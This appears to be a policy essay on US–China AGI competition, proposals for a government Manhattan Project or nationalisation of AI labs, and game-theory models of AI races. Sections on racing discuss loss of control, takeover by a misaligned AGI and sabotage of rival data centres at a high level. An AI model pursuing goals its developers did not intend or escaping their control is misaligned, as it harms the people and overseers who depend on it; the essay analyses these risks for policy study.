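Much of this evidence is from 2025 or early 2026, and opinion in China has since shifted. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may represent only the journal's view, and a warning about runaway AI is not evidence of a plan to build it. But it suggests that some people close to the leadership take the possibility more seriously than Chan's February account implies.

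### The founders who want AGI

Chan's Brookings article names two exceptions to the pattern he describes, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Liang said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", and a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 confirmed that he was still devoted to building it, Thompson reports. In a speech in autumn 2025, Wu predicted that AI would move beyond AGI to a superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu also has a commercial reason to say this, since Alibaba sells the computing power that such systems would need.

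Both men run private businesses, so their ambitions don't contradict Chan's claim about the government. Chan himself quotes similar statements from the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and says that many of China's top AI leaders talk about AGI openly and often. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute described himself to Thompson as an outlier for thinking Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe. Chorzempa describes the firms as fast followers that expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security without doing it themselves.

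Chan's case is therefore much stronger about the government than about the companies. Several of China's leading labs name AGI as their goal, although Chan told Congress that the country's "AI industry as a whole" was more focused on other races.

The state also has close ties to these founders. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting in early 2026. Beijing could help one of these companies build AGI by providing cheap power, public contracts and protection from foreign competitors, without adopting AGI as a national aim.

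In *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS study from August 2026, Jacob Stokes uses four "lenses", or interpretations, to examine whether China is pursuing AGI. He finds that the best description is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He also finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but might never become the guiding aim of China's AI community.

### Signs of a race

Official wording fits either view, so Beijing's use of money, chips and models is more useful evidence. Chan would expect a government sprinting towards AGI to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, bring computing power under central control, and push companies to keep their best models closed. In February 2026 he saw Beijing doing none of these. A central budget line for AGI and secrecy about the most advanced models would also be signs of a sprint.

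Nobody on either side of the debate has identified a central Chinese budget for AGI. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. Chan sees a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but one meant to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the domestic market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023. The chip programme shows that outsiders can detect a national effort of this size, at least when it involves large factories. An AGI project inside a few existing data centres would be easier to hide.

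**Chip imports.** After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. This is some of the best evidence for Chan's view, because the government knowingly left Chinese labs with less computing power than they could have had. That decision would make more sense if leaders expected a long contest and wanted to stop depending on American suppliers than if they expected someone to win the race within two or three years.

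China plans to link its data centres to provide computing as a public utility, not to pool it for one lab. In July 2026, officials and engineers in Shanghai presented a national computing grid as a decades-long project. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that users would draw on it as easily as they switch on a light. Such a grid could later make it easier to direct computing power to a single developer, but in February Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent.

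**Secrecy and open-weight releases.** China has changed more in this area, although it still publishes its models. Open release has served the country well. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the USCC. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* recounts that at the Shanghai conference in July, the leaders of Chinese labs said the government had not pressured them to close their models, and Xi again spoke in favour of open source.

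The commerce ministry met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including some not yet released, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the draft as part of the routine management of technology trade.

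China's draft export controls cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Some of the rules seem to be more about security than AGI. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or someone runs it on servers abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

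An end to open releases would be weaker evidence of a race than a central budget or a single lab with first claim on the country's chips. DeepSeek openly pursues AGI while publishing its models, and a government could end open releases for other reasons, such as preventing cyberattacks or gaining leverage in trade talks. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process that allowed them to release models openly and license them overseas. Zhipu had released the weights of GLM-5.3, but Moonshot had not yet released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

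## Should Washington run the effort or leave it to private firms?

The United States has no national AGI project. Some Americans want the government to take over part or all of the work private companies now do, either because they think China will otherwise get ahead or steal the results, or because they don't trust the companies' owners with such a powerful technology. Their opponents think that the United States leads because its firms compete and that officials would waste that lead.

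The proposals differ in how much they would change. Washington could pay private companies to build AGI, much as it pays them to build aircraft. It could put them under military-style security and direction, or own them.

### The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). It asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

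All twelve commissioners approved the report. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) presented the unanimous vote as a sign of strong bipartisan agreement on China. The commissioners voted on 32 recommendations together, so the result does not show how many would have backed the AGI programme on its own, although they did choose it as one of the ten most important.

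The commission named two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, which makes it hard for a company to plan a data centre that takes years to build and pay off. A long contract would make the investment less risky.

The defence secretary would also give AI equipment and services a "DX rating", the higher of two levels in a system that puts government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball explains that the government would get priority for every AI chip Nvidia sold and for the chips already in American data centres. It would also get priority for AI models, training data from specialist suppliers, and the electrical transformers that data centres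 need. A DX rating would not let the government seize a company, but Ball thought it came close to giving officials command over any resource they considered necessary for AGI.

The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but also said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A company could meet the first standard and claim to have fulfilled its contract while still being far from the second.

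Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, justified it to Axios early in 2025 by saying that everyone in the field seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power.

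### Thin evidence and missing details

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had published no evidence for Helberg's claim about China. The commission's report of almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely found that the targets for industry size in China's 2017 AI plan suggested ordinary growth. He compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, although it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

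Lovely also found technical mistakes, including references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the text, but they reveal little about what China was doing. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and by 2024 a plan from 2017 was weak evidence either way. Johnson and the CSET researchers have since made a much better case than the commission did, though they have not found a central AGI programme.

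Kuiken replied that Washington should not wait for such evidence. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He was speaking shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many Americans. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that he worried less about a lack of regulation than about American complacency while China surged ahead.

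DeepSeek's success supports the view that a Chinese lab can catch up faster than Americans expect. But Kuiken's argument would justify an American programme whatever the evidence showed, and it could apply to any technology in which China might be ahead, so it doesn't help in deciding how many billions to spend.

Ball was less concerned with China than with what the programme would do. He found no detail in the report beyond the recommendation itself, which he suspected someone had added late to test the public's reaction. The report named no leader or budget, although the programme might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had different technical approaches, and someone would have to choose between them or merge the companies. Many of their researchers were not American citizens, so a secret programme might have to exclude them. It was also unclear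 whether the military would let the public use the finished system. Meanwhile, the government was pursuing competition cases against some of the same companies, including one that might break up Google.

Ball also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. He thought AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which modern armies need but nobody thinks of as a weapon. In 1942 the government wanted a handful of bombs, whereas a general-purpose technology has millions of uses, and it is hard to see how one programme could discover and develop them all.

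A centrally directed race might even suit China better. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom Ball quotes, thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with the Nvidia chips it was then importing. It hadn't done so because it hadn't centralised its resources. If Washington made the race a contest of state mobilisation, it might encourage Beijing to do so.

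Some of Ball's doubts now look mistaken. He expected much larger models to disappoint, and he wondered whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. American companies now run gigawatt sites, and their models have improved greatly. But his question about what the government would add is now harder to answer, because private companies have already built much of what a state programme might have provided.

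Kuiken answered only some of this in his interview with Axios. He said the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as it had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so it would not have to merge them. The commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he agreed there were risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way, but he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Many people who oppose a government programme would agree with that reason for preferring an American victory, but it doesn't explain why the government would be more likely to win than OpenAI or Google.

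The commission has since turned to other proposals. In 2025 it called for a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its AI proposals of November 2026, summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), concern China's access to American technology and America's use of Chinese models. Some sensitive users, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would need independent security reviews and time-limited permission to run Chinese open-weight models. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

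### Aschenbrenner's security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different case for state involvement five months before the commission reported. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think a start-up could handle superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the risk of theft. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. Research secrets can be just as valuable, because a rival who learns how a method works can skip the failed experiments. *The Project*, the chapter that sets out his solution, combines this danger with the pressure of competition, since a company that slows down to improve security or safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. The government could impose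 the same rules on everyone, vet the staff and move the most sensitive work into classified facilities.

There was good evidence that the companies' security was weak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) used RAND's five-level security scale. A developer at level three could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but only the top levels offer protection against a hostile state. In 2024, no AI company had reached level three.

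In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner made the more alarming forecast that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and Chinese models are still some months behind. This gap would be surprising if Chinese developers had obtained everything the American labs knew, but it does not rule out smaller thefts.

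Many of American officials' complaints are about distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Guards and background checks would do little to stop it as long as companies sold access to their models. A government project could prevent it by selling nothing to the public, but then Americans couldn't use the technology either.

State control alone wouldn't make a project secure. Most fabrication and packaging of AI chips takes place in Taiwan, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could contain hidden Chinese back doors. Moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. The Manhattan Project had far tighter security than any modern AI lab, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

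Aschenbrenner expected something closer to defence contracting than to soldiers seizing the labs, with AI labs and cloud companies joining the government in a single venture. The government would control that venture in practice, whoever held the shares. The government already protects secrets at privately owned weapons makers, so his security argument supports strict rules and supervision more than it supports public ownership.

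Aschenbrenner is an unlikely advocate of state control. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, quotes him as saying that he believes in the private sector and would almost never want heavy government involvement in industry. He makes an exception for superintelligence because he considers it a matter of national defence. He trusts American checks and balances, which have survived for more than 200 years, to keep the government from abusing the technology. But courts and legislators would find it difficult to prevent abuse if the most important decisions were classified. Aschenbrenner also invests in AI companies, which would benefit if governments and investors accepted his account of how fast AI is advancing.

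Belfield suggested sharing the work with American allies. Governments and companies would start with a pilot project, increase their spending if it worked, and later bring the remaining frontier projects into it. Members would get access to advanced chips in return for following common security rules. Belfield thought other countries would find such a project more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American one. But it would need agreement among several governments, and he expected institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, while Aschenbrenner's timetable left about three years.

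### What the Manhattan Project cost

The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project through 1945. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since then, so that is about $35 billion in today's money. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944.

Segal counts $109 billion in private American AI investment for 2024, about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The largest data-centre operators were forecast to spend roughly $400 billion in 2025, more than eleven times the project's cost.

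Adjusting only for inflation understates the scale of the Manhattan Project, because the American economy was much smaller then. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of national output. The same share today would be about $125 billion, which is close to private AI investment in 2024 but less than a third of the data-centre figure for 2025.

In the 1940s the government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have financed a project that had no commercial customers and that scientists could not be sure would work. AI companies today have investors willing to fund them and hundreds of millions of users. A programme the size of the Manhattan Project would add much less to private efforts than the original did, so the case for one has to rest on what private money does not provide, such as secrecy, common security rules or public control.

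In some ways the comparison with the bomb is better than it looks. More than four-fifths of the bomb project's money went on producing uranium and plutonium, and most of its workers built or ran industrial plants. AI companies also spend heavily on large buildings, specialised machinery and electricity. Kuiken was right that industry did much of the wartime work. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state.

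But the Army owned the plants and everything they made, and decided who could know about them. The commission's recommendation does not specify who would own an AGI built under its contracts. If the companies kept it, taxpayers would have helped pay for a private product. If the government took it, the programme would be much closer to nationalisation than Kuiken's description suggests.

### Public ownership for the sake of democracy

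Other advocates of public ownership care less about beating China than about the companies' power. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control it. Ackerman points out that some people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

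Ackerman suspects that some of these warnings help companies attract investors by making their products seem powerful. Outsiders can't see into the labs, so they have no good way to tell real warnings from sales pitches. A public owner could let independent people inspect the work. But a secretive government agency might be no more open, and regulators could demand access to private labs without public ownership.

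One of Ackerman's complaints is unfair. Anthropic had drafted a bill under which regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill or injure up to 50. A threshold for banning a product in advance does not make smaller harms legal, although this one might be poorly chosen.

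Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. In an essay republished by Portside, an AI industry veteran called for nationalising "key parts" of AI because a runaway system could disrupt electricity, water, food supplies and financial markets. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued for public AI on security grounds in *National Security Case for AI* (2024).

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalisation as a rescue. They argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because new models are expensive and go out of date within months, and Chinese and open-weight competitors give away systems that are nearly as good. If the companies failed, their researchers and products would still be useful to the public.

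The government would then split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices, as many do for water and electricity. Schneier and Sanders think these public labs could be more open about their models, keep them free of advertising and avoid paying for several nearly identical training runs. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

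Schneier and Sanders's public labs would make AI more useful to ordinary people rather than try to build AGI. The two writers call that aim "fanciful" and "anti-social", and want public ownership partly to stop its pursuit. The commission, by contrast, wanted public money to reach AGI sooner. Anyone who proposes nationalising AI therefore has to say what the government would do with it.

In practice, their plan could also make it hard for public labs to keep top people, because it would bring leading researchers' pay into line with the civil service. The plan accepts that some would leave, but if Google and other private labs survived the crash, they could hire the best researchers, and the public labs might quickly fall behind. That would matter less if the goal were to run useful existing models than if it were to stay ahead of China.

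*On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an earlier essay on Schneier's website, proposed giving people a public alternative while leaving private developers in business. This would avoid the cost of buying the companies and let people compare public and private AI. But it would do little about the dangers that worry Ackerman, because the private labs could continue as before.

The American left is also divided over nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership of half of the big AI companies. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further, on the grounds that if executives are right that AI will destroy a great many livelihoods, they have little basis for objecting when the public claims a share. In the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI to make labour cheaper, and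 that public ownership would not change its effect on workers.

### The case for private development

Adam Thierer, a technology policy specialist, makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. The term "soft nationalisation" more often refers to growing government control through contracts, rules and security powers, without a change of owner. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) said he was stunned by how quickly China had caught up. He thinks government control would make the United States less able to compete.

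Thierer calls markets a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which idea will work, so it helps to have several companies betting their own money on different ones. If one is wrong, its investors lose money and a rival continues. Under government ownership, officials would have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support. A mistake would then affect the whole country's effort, and the officials responsible might be slow to admit it.

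The history of American AI only partly supports this argument. OpenAI's o1 model introduced a way to get better answers by letting a model use more computing power on each question, and competitors soon built similar systems. But competing firms can also converge on whatever seems most likely to make money. The American labs have all concentrated on large language models, a narrowness that Hannas and colleagues criticise, and Schneier and Sanders add that the best American models behave much alike.

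A central programme can also try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project developed three ways to enrich uranium, produced plutonium, and built two kinds of bomb. It could do this because the government put speed ahead of cost. Thierer's argument is more persuasive against a programme that has to choose a single supplier or method to stay within its budget.

Private firms have more money to spend on AI than the government does. Schneier and Sanders estimate that federal spending on research and development in all fields is about $200 billion a year. The data-centre investment forecast for 2025 was twice that. Some of that investment pays for computers that serve customers rather than for research, but a public AGI project would need many of the same machines. Congress would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other programmes to replace even part of it.

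Congress might fund a government-run effort in a war or a national emergency. Private funding can also disappear. Schneier and Sanders describe how expectations of trillion-dollar valuations in June gave way by August to falling share prices and doubts that the labs would ever be profitable. A long slump could leave the United States dependent on companies that could no longer afford to train frontier models. Washington therefore has a reason to plan for a crash, although it could lend the companies money or place orders with them without taking them over.

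Private ownership also provides a check on the state. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warned that giving the government a stake in AI companies would invite surveillance and control of citizens (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). An independent company can refuse a contract, go to court or publish its objections. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance. The head of a government AI agency who refused the same request could be fired.

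The protection is limited when only a few companies make the best models. These companies want government contracts and permits, and the Pentagon can punish a refusal, as Anthropic's supply-chain designation shows. Voters also cannot remove the owners of a company that abuses its power. Ackerman and Sacks both fear concentrated control of AI, but Ackerman thinks democratic government is the remedy, while Sacks thinks it is the greater danger. Ownership could also affect how carefully developers build AGI.

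Thierer prefers general regulation and broad taxes. Samuel Hammond, an economist quoted in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, goes a little further and sees a plausible case for a public fund that would share in the profits of powerful AI. He does not endorse the senator's half stake or government seats on company boards. If AI made a few investors extraordinarily rich, such a fund would spread some of the gains without putting officials in charge of research.

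### How likely nationalisation is

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism reports that he told the same audience nationalisation didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Altman has an obvious interest in the question, but there are good reasons to agree with his forecast.

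Buying the companies would be extremely expensive. If OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth $1 trillion, a half stake in each would together cost as much as the government spends on all research and development in five years. That purchase would not include Google, which owns more computing power than either. A purchase would look affordable only if prices collapsed, which Schneier and Sanders expect might happen.

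The Constitution requires just compensation for private property taken for public use, which would make it hard for the government to take the companies for less than the market price. The president's power to seize companies without Congress is also limited. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies, but a majority would have to be willing to oppose some of the richest firms in the world and their shareholders.

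Even with the money and legal authority to nationalise AI companies, Washington might struggle to run them. Ball doubted that a government which was subsidising, investigating and trying to break up technology companies at the same time would be a better steward of AGI than the companies themselves. Washington would also need to keep researchers who could earn far more elsewhere. It could partly solve this problem by using private contractors, which run most of the national laboratories and can pay above civil-service rates, but it would then give up some of the direct control that nationalisation was meant to provide.

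These obstacles apply mainly to government ownership. Multiyear contracts and DX-rated orders would use powers and methods the government already has, and Hammond notes that it can also influence companies through its purchasing rules. Aschenbrenner's prediction could come true without Washington buying shares, but the companies and Congress would have to accept far more government control than they have so far. He expected them to do so once the approach of superintelligence had frightened them enough.

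## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Several researchers argue that a national effort to build AGI would make the United States less safe even if it succeeded, whereas supporters usually assume that getting there first would make the country safer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford, argues that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is a better reason not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI. Both papers appeal to a country's own interests, so a reader doesn't have to put humanity's welfare above American security to accept their arguments.

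### Three dangers that follow from decisive power

Katzke and Futerman take two premises from people who favour a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over all others. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The United States could accept coming second if the advantage were smaller, and other governments would have no reason to race if they did not see what was at stake.

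A state would gain a decisive advantage only if AI increased its military power suddenly, since a gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer protect itself by threatening to retaliate.

**War.** If China believed that an American project was about to achieve this, it would expect to lose its main protection against the United States. It might attack the data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could try to hide the project, but its buildings, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. China might hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but the race would then be so close that either side would risk losing by slowing down for safety. Spying makes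 the problem worse, because successful theft would erase the American lead, while security good enough to prevent it would give China more reason to attack.

**Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own developers if it pursued goals they did not intend. It would also have to improve very quickly to outpace every rival, leaving its developers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should think loss of control both more likely and more harmful, though they do not estimate how likely it is.

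Winning the race could end liberal democracy in the United States. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. If the project were built quickly and in secret, voters and courts would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

This argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive. It is weaker against someone who wants an economic lead, or who expects a military advantage that a rival could survive. The danger of war also depends on whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive. American companies have openly pursued it for years, and China has not attacked their data centres. If that is because Chinese leaders don't expect it to be decisive, the argument for racing is wrong to assume that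 they do.

### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as a system at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Many people who favour racing admit that such a system could be dangerous, but expect researchers to make it safe by aligning it, which means getting it to act as its developers intend.

Alignment would prevent only one of the five catastrophes that the two philosophers consider credible, a takeover by a misaligned AGI. A small group could still use an obedient AGI to seize power. A rival could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could damage one institution after another until society collapsed. People could also gradually hand over control to AI because their competitors were doing so. These dangers have different causes, so rejecting one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. They could also arise long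 after the first AGI, so the country that won the race could still face them.

Many of the remedies depend on slow social processes. Better AI might help researchers align the next model, but it would do little to speed up a public debate or settle a dispute between the US and China.

Racing could also undermine the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Advocates of speed point out that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and that these models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer can stop. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrived.

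Some evidence suggests that competition makes developers less careful. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing for Perry World House, found that leading labs had cut outside testing to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to better safety procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each stated in their policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. But these companies were competing mainly with one another, so their behaviour is better evidence of the effects of commercial pressure than of rivalry with China.

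### Whether both sides could hold back

A race could be harmful to everyone and still be hard to avoid. Its supporters often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, where a higher number means a better result for the country making the choice:

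| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Neither country would gain by starting a race, but each would join if the other started one. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. An inspection system could provide that much confidence without being perfect. However, if racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

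Another of their examples shows why a rational government might race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they would go ahead. An agreement could change their minds only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

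Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. This argument was more convincing in 2024. Companies now run data centres of this size for ordinary customers, and an inspector could not tell from the outside what a model was learning. In an essay for Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier research Katzke and Futerman use, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so alike, and so closely connected, that inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. This might help with weapons, but it would not stop a company from building superintelligence for commercial use.

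Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate. Racing then gains a country nothing if its rival holds back, but it is still the better choice if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on influencing the rival's choice. They argue that racing by the United States could persuade Beijing that it had to race too, while deterrence or an agreement could make China less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

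### A model of how competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, which shows how teams that would all prefer a safe result can end up taking large risks. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, so a team can raise its score by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

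A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds its rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can match its score only by cutting its own safety to *s* − *d*. That is also the chance that the follower's AI would work, so overtaking is worth *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

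*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader therefore cannot be safer than *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity, without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. With no lead, two hostile teams take no precautions.

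Armstrong and colleagues also found that better information can increase the danger. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities could fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the model, a team takes more risks once it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength, but at lower enmity, knowing everyone's strength is safer than knowing only their own. With complete enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

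These teams choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities get ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk they could settle into either racing or restraint, and at high risk permanent racing is no longer stable. Hidden progress is harmful in this model, because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Knowing a rival's exact position may encourage a last-minute gamble, but a firm can more easily keep going slowly if it sees that its rival has not sped up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

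*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. In the model, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. If leaders fear a catastrophe enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. If the countries are nearly level and their leaders fear defeat more, both race. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can widen the range of conditions in which they pause, since neither side is confident of winning. The 15% figure is a rough estimate from surveys of researchers. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions.

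### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries won't trust each other to hold back, they might threaten to wreck any project that comes close to giving one of them dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason not to race, and MAIM would use that danger to prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that they are analysing a situation that may soon exist and do not advocate attacks.

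*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threats could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. States have done similar things before, as when the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme. Deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and damage it.

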